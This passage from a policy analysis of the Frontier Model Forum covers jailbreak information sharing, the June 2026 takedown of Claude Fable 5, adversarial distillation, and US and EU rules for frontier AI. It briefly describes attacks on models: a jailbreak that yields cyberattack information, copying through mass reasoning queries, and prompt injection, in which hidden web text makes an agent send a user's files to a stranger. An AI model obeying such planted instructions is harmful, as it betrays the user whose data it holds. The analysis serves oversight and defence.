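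A dispute between two members soon tested these distinctions. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos model with safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak that they believed gave access to information useful in a cyberattack. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary. The next day the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it took the model offline for everyone.

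Herrera and Nolan do not mention the Forum's channel, and Amazon may have contacted Anthropic without it. Either way, Amazon's notice to Anthropic was information sharing, and withdrawing the model was incident response. Jassy's call was also voluntary, but its consequences were as severe as any a mandatory report could have brought. The Forum had warned a month earlier that firms stop sharing information when they fear regulatory penalties, and the episode gave firms reason to fear them.

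It also exposed a weakness in relying on firms to handle such problems privately. Anthropic said the jailbreak was simple and other available models could produce the same results. If so, the finding was relevant to several companies, yet the government acted against only one. The think-tank CNAS argued in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that federal agencies should have a standing process to reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on other developers' models and judge its severity before deciding what to do. Information shared through the Forum could help with this, but only if firms were willing to show it to officials.

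### Use against companies that copy models

In spring 2026, member firms began using the channel to address distillation of their models by outsiders, a task with a more obvious commercial benefit. Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Developers often use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief published on 23 February, covers distillation by outsiders, who often gain access covertly and break the developer's terms of use.

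Someone copying a model might send it thousands of hard mathematics problems, ask for the full reasoning behind each answer, and train their own model on the results. They might also ask it to correct reasoning they submit, or to grade answers and explain the marks. Copying is hard to detect because each of these requests can also come from a legitimate user. A company sees only its own traffic, so a rival's description of a suspicious pattern could help it recognise a copying campaign.

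Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three firms were exchanging information through the Forum to detect copying by Chinese competitors. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think-tank, treated the news as an announcement by the firms and called it a "strong first step". The Forum has not explained whether this exchange falls under the 2025 agreement. The copying could count as a "threat" if breaking the terms of use makes access unauthorised.

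Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee on 4 June that distillation is a safety problem because a student model can acquire its teacher's abilities without its safeguards. In Meserole (2026), *The AI Security Landscape*, he argued that foreign states could use copied abilities to attack the United States, and that once a copied model is released openly, criminals can use it without worrying about safeguards. He pointed to attackers' use of a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company accused of copying American models. This is evidence that attackers use openly available models, but it does not establish how much copying contributed to the model's usefulness to them.

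Commercial protection is plainly also a motive. If a competitor copied a model and added excellent safeguards, most of the safety argument would disappear, but the original developer would still lose business and want to block the copier. The Forum's brief makes the two motives hard to separate because it lists general reasoning among the abilities whose theft creates a risk, so by its account nearly any successful copying is a safety problem. The safety argument is much stronger for blocking attempts to extract skill in hacking or weapons-related science, and the firms could show that they put safety first by giving those attempts priority.

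The law also seems less settled on sharing information about distillation than about jailbreaks. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what firms may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Two firms that fix the same jailbreak don't harm a competitor, but if they use shared information to cut off the same rival, the arrangement looks more like a joint refusal to deal, even if they have good reasons.

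The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think-tank, argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* that industry defences against copying are necessary but insufficient, and that government should act as well.

### How much outsiders should know

The Future of Life Institute wrote of the agreement in its July 2025 summary, "Details on implementation and use are unclear." The Forum has since described the permitted uses and some of what members exchanged, but much of that criticism still applies.

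In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+. All four had signed the same agreement. The grade combines ten indicators, including whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and how it engages with proposed safety laws, so it is a poor measure of how the Forum's channel performs.

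Barton-Cooper and Gleave want member firms to use the Forum's information-sharing channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. They also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic pay outside researchers for jailbreaks related to CBRN weapons but require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore be unable to warn the other companies. The company that received the report might share it through the Forum, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has direct experience of these arrangements and some professional interest in a larger role for outside testers.

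The Forum's reasons for confidentiality are that some material would help attackers if it became public, and that firms share less when they expect to lose a competitive advantage, be penalized or be sued. The risk of a lawsuit may also affect a firm that receives a report from a rival, since the report creates a record that the firm knew about a flaw.

These are strong reasons to keep the contents of reports secret, but weaker reasons to withhold statistics about them. The Forum could publish the number of reports in each category and the typical time to a fix without describing any jailbreak or naming any company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose similar statistics for an independent clearing house, modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws since 1988. With only six members, outsiders might guess which firm a figure refers to, but annual figures for the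 whole group would reduce that risk. A target for the number of reports could also encourage trivial ones, which counting serious and minor reports separately would help to reduce.

That separation requires a common measure of severity, which the firms lacked when they signed the agreement. After restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of such a measure, developed with partners in its Glasswing cybersecurity programme. In November 2026 the Forum proposed its own rating system, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The system resembles CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws, and grades a jailbreak by how much ability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

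## How the Forum positioned itself as US policy turned deregulatory

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which aimed to strengthen American "dominance" in AI and called for an AI Action Plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), published on 6 February, blamed Biden's order for "burdensome government requirements" and asked the public what the Plan should contain.

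In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center, a testing body within the standards agency NIST, kept its work on national-security risks and became industry's main point of contact for testing. In May, the House had passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

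The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome, and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* called the order "legally dubious". The institute campaigns for stricter rules and could be expected to oppose the order, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law.

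### What the Forum asked for

The Forum answered the request for information on 14 March 2025, a day before the deadline. Its *FMF Response* (2025) presented the Forum's work as a matter of national security and public safety, and concentrated on CBRN and advanced cyber threats. It argued that the country could gain the benefits of AI only by managing those risks.

Most of its requests have some counterpart in the Action Plan:

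| The Forum's request, March 2025 | The White House's Action Plan, July 2025 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in the science of measuring advanced AI, with NIST and the national laboratories | NIST, the Energy Department and other science agencies should develop the science of evaluating models | Close |
| Lead the development of international standards, to reduce fragmentation and align security practices | Use American influence in international bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian governments | Partial, with more stress on rivalry with China |
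| Work more closely with foreign testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute | No equivalent recommendation | None |
| Support voluntary testing by government experts before and after release | CAISI should test frontier models for national-security risks in partnership with developers | Close |
| Create national-security testbeds at places such as Sandia National Laboratories | Build testbeds for trying out AI in fields such as farming, transport and health care | Partial, with a more commercial purpose |
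| Coordinate the security agencies and learn how others could use foreign models | CAISI and other agencies should assess rivals' AI systems | Close |

These matches do not prove that the Forum influenced the Plan. The government received more than 10,000 comments, and several larger organisations wanted similar things. According to Just Security, a legal and policy journal that compared the submissions, Google and two Washington think-tanks also called for the government to work with private laboratories on security threats. Much of what the Forum wanted already existed, and the Forum often asked the government to "continue" its support. Even direct borrowing would be hard to detect, because the National Science Foundation required commenters to let the government reuse their text without attribution.

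The Forum also took care in how it cited earlier policy. It supported its case for international standards by citing Trump's 2019 order on American leadership in AI, and wrote that his first administration had recognised the country's "vital role". It didn't name a president when it drew on "recent AI National Security Memorandums", which presumably include the one Biden signed in October 2024.

The Forum did not comment on whether the government should impose binding rules on developers or whether Congress should override state laws, even though the request had listed "regulation and governance" among the topics on which officials wanted advice. It praised NIST but did not mention the agency's US AI Safety Institute by name, although it had joined the institute's consortium as a founding member in February 2024.

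### From "safe" to "secure" and back

The Forum describes its purpose near the start of each public comment, so changes in its wording are easy to follow. Before Trump returned to office, it sent the US AI Safety Institute two comments, *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024) and *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024). After the March submission, it wrote *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), on a planned standard for testing AI, and *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026).

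| Date | Recipient | What the Forum said it was dedicated to |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | "safe development and deployment" |
| December 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | "safe development and deployment" |
| March 2025 | White House | "secure development and deployment" |
| September 2025 | NIST | "safe development" |
| March 2026 | CAISI | "secure development and deployment" |

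The Forum's wording changed between December 2024 and March 2025, but the change did not last. Six months later, under the same administration, the Forum was again telling NIST that it worked for "safe development". The obvious reason it returned to "secure" in 2026 is that CAISI had asked specifically about security. The Forum also used the word "safety" in March 2025, in the heading "Supporting the science of AI security and safety".

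The Forum also began to drop "Safety" from its name for the policies themselves. In April 2025 it called its series of technical reports "Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks". By the June report, the series was called "Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks", although a box on the first page still used the old term. The Forum's annual report that December also omitted "Safety" from the title of the February brief on thresholds, though its list of publications kept the original title.

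The Forum appears to have given no reason for the new name, so any explanation is an inference. The June report came out about two weeks after "Safety" was removed from the AI Safety Institute's name, which suggests a political motive. But the Forum was already using both terms in April, when it introduced the series. The shorter term also fits the member firms' policies better, since only Amazon's and Google's have "Safety" in their titles. Meta's is called a Frontier AI Framework and Microsoft's a Frontier Governance Framework.

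The Frontier Model Forum meanwhile kept "safety" in its mission statement. An earlier version of its *Our mission* page refers to "frontier AI safety", and the current version refers to "frontier AI safety and security".

### Adaptation, continuity or self-regulation

One explanation is that the Forum adapted to a government that disliked talk of AI safety. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. The Forum held a side event there called "Securing the Future of AI", and a month later it described its purpose to the White House without the word "safe". It also appealed to Trump's 2019 order and did not mention the AI Safety Institute, which is consistent with this explanation.

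The Frontier Model Forum also made a smaller change consistent with the shift in US policy. In September 2024 it noted that marginal risk can be the wrong measure for harms such as bias, where it matters more whether a system is biased at all. The Forum left out this qualification when it explained marginal risk to NIST a year later, after the White House had told NIST to remove references to diversity from its guidance on AI risk. The omission may mean nothing, because the later passage was short.

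The best evidence against this explanation is that the Forum's requests hardly changed. In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum wanted the government to study how attackers might use AI, develop tests based on those threats, and involve scientists with laboratory experience. It also wanted the international network of AI safety institutes to help set norms for reporting test results. Three months later it asked the White House to work with foreign institutes. That request had little political appeal and no counterpart in the Action Plan, so an organisation that only wanted to please the new government would probably have left it out.

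This supports the view that the Forum kept to its existing position. It had written in September 2024 that security is "inextricably linked with safety", and it had published a brief on protecting models from theft that July. Its September 2025 comment repeats its recommendations from a year earlier to compare models with existing tools, consult specialists in the relevant science, and distinguish a model from the finished system built around it. Continuity explains the substance well, but not why the Forum changed the first sentence of its submission in March 2025. Adaptation is the more natural explanation for that change. The Forum could change its vocabulary easily because it had always concentrated on risks that a security-minded government would recognise.

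Critics of self-regulation have a different concern, which applies under any administration. Legislators may conclude that they don't need to act if companies can point to detailed safety policies and an organisation that develops best practice. This concern is reasonable, because the Forum has used its public comments to ask for research, voluntary testing and technical standards, but never for a duty that a company could be punished for breaking.

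The Forum's defenders can reply that legislators cannot write good rules for a practice that nobody has worked out. The frameworks gave California and the European Union something to build on, and the Forum did not argue against either law in its comments. This is a good answer to the charge that voluntary work prevents regulation, but it is less convincing on the content of regulation, because companies that first define good practice also influence how strict later laws are.

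### Whether the Forum lobbies

The Forum states on its website that it "does not engage in lobbying", although its registration as a 501(c)(6) organisation, the tax category for trade associations, allows it to lobby freely.

The statement's accuracy depends on how lobbying is defined. Federal disclosure law generally does not count testimony to a congressional committee or a reply to a public request for comments as lobbying, so the Forum's published comments are consistent with its policy. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, gave Fortune (2023) a broader definition when the Forum was founded, saying that any organisation's attempt to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. The March submission meets that definition because the Forum recommended how the government should spend money and organise its agencies. Fagan also expected lawmakers to treat the Forum cautiously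 while using its expertise, which seems a sensible way to read its comments.

The member firms lobby separately and are much less reserved than the Forum. In submissions of March 2025, Google and OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws, Just Security reported. Google particularly wanted this for laws affecting frontier models, and opposed disclosure rules that could reveal trade secrets. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the government, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Anthropic wanted to keep the institute and give it a firmer legal basis. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI bill, while OpenAI had urged the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead of imposing separate duties.

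These disagreements offer a simpler explanation for the Forum's silence on state law. Each member firm has a seat on the board, and the Forum works by consensus, so it can say little about a question that divides its members. Silence also helps the Forum keep its reputation as a technical organisation, while firms that want weaker state laws can still argue for them under their own names.

### How voluntary policies became legal duties

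California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that have trained a frontier model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they set thresholds, apply mitigations and use outside assessors. The Forum had adopted the same term in June.

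A company might promise to add certain safeguards before releasing any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, then release one without them. Before 2026, customers or journalists might have complained about the broken promise. Under SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

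The law leaves the most important decision, the choice of thresholds and safeguards, to the company. The company can also weaken them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as it explained why. California does set a minimum scope by defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. That is far below the UK risk register's definition of a catastrophe, which the Forum had cited.

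The European Union goes further with its AI Act, which imposes binding duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a recognised way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must still comply with the Act by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused.

A signatory must write a safety and security framework, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and send regulators a report on each covered model. The code covers harmful manipulation as well as the Forum's three domains. With some exceptions, it also calls for independent outside evaluation, which the Forum had recommended only "where appropriate". The Future of Life Institute judged at the end of 2025 that companies' practices still lacked the rigour, measurability and transparency envisaged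 in the code.

The laws also need a clear test of which models they cover. The Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. That definition stays current as models improve, but a company could dispute which performance tests count. Legislators instead set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives these as 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California and New York, so European law covers models trained with a tenth as much computation. The state thresholds were still in law when Rijo wrote in October 2026, ten months after Trump's order against state laws.

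### Washington in 2026

In January 2026 federal officials returned to the kind of question the Forum works on, when CAISI published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), about AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. The Frontier Model Forum replied on 9 March, welcoming CAISI's plan for voluntary guidelines and naming four dangers: agents that take harmful actions, leaks of private data, tampering during training, and careless configuration.

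The Forum emphasised prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, an assistant asked to summarise a web page might follow hidden text telling it to send the user's files to a stranger. The Forum, whose members sell such agents, called this weakness "currently unsolved". It asked the government to fund research on the problem, develop repeatable tests, and give guidance on which tools an agent should be able to use. It did not propose that companies hold back agents that fail those tests.

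In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, his June statement to the House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) promised to refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures" and cited the Forum's policy against lobbying. He mainly argued that the hacking skills of the newest models should not have surprised anyone. Researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. Leading models scored around 80% in early 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos then reached 93%.

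The argument is useful to policymakers, who could have prepared earlier, but it also makes the new models sound less alarming. A model can still cross a dangerous threshold when the trend is steady, as the Forum assumes in its own reports on thresholds.

Meserole did express policy preferences. He told the subcommittee that policymakers should strengthen existing channels for sharing information "rather than creating entirely new channels", and that building on trusted relationships would be faster than setting up new institutions. This may be good advice, but it favours arrangements that the Forum and its members already run. He also pointed to work at INCITS, an American standards body, on a formal standard for managing the risks of frontier AI. Such a standard could make the firms' frameworks easier to compare, and legislators could later refer to it in law.

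The federal government had by then moved partly away from the hands-off approach of early 2025. A May 2026 Guardian report, which Meserole cited, described a deal in which technology companies would let the government review models for national-security risks before release. This resembled the voluntary testing the Forum had requested a year earlier. But the administration, though opposed to general rules for AI, was willing to act forcefully against a single product with little warning to the company, as its June order on Claude Fable 5 showed.

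This combination is uncomfortable for developers, since voluntary cooperation gives them no assurance about what the government will do next. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body for frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which drew on reporting by The Information. The firms had first wanted federal oversight. Their model was FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

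FINRA would be hard to copy because it has legal powers that the Forum lacks. Most brokers who deal with the public must belong to it by law, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Under a new authority without these powers, companies would be as free to leave as they are now.
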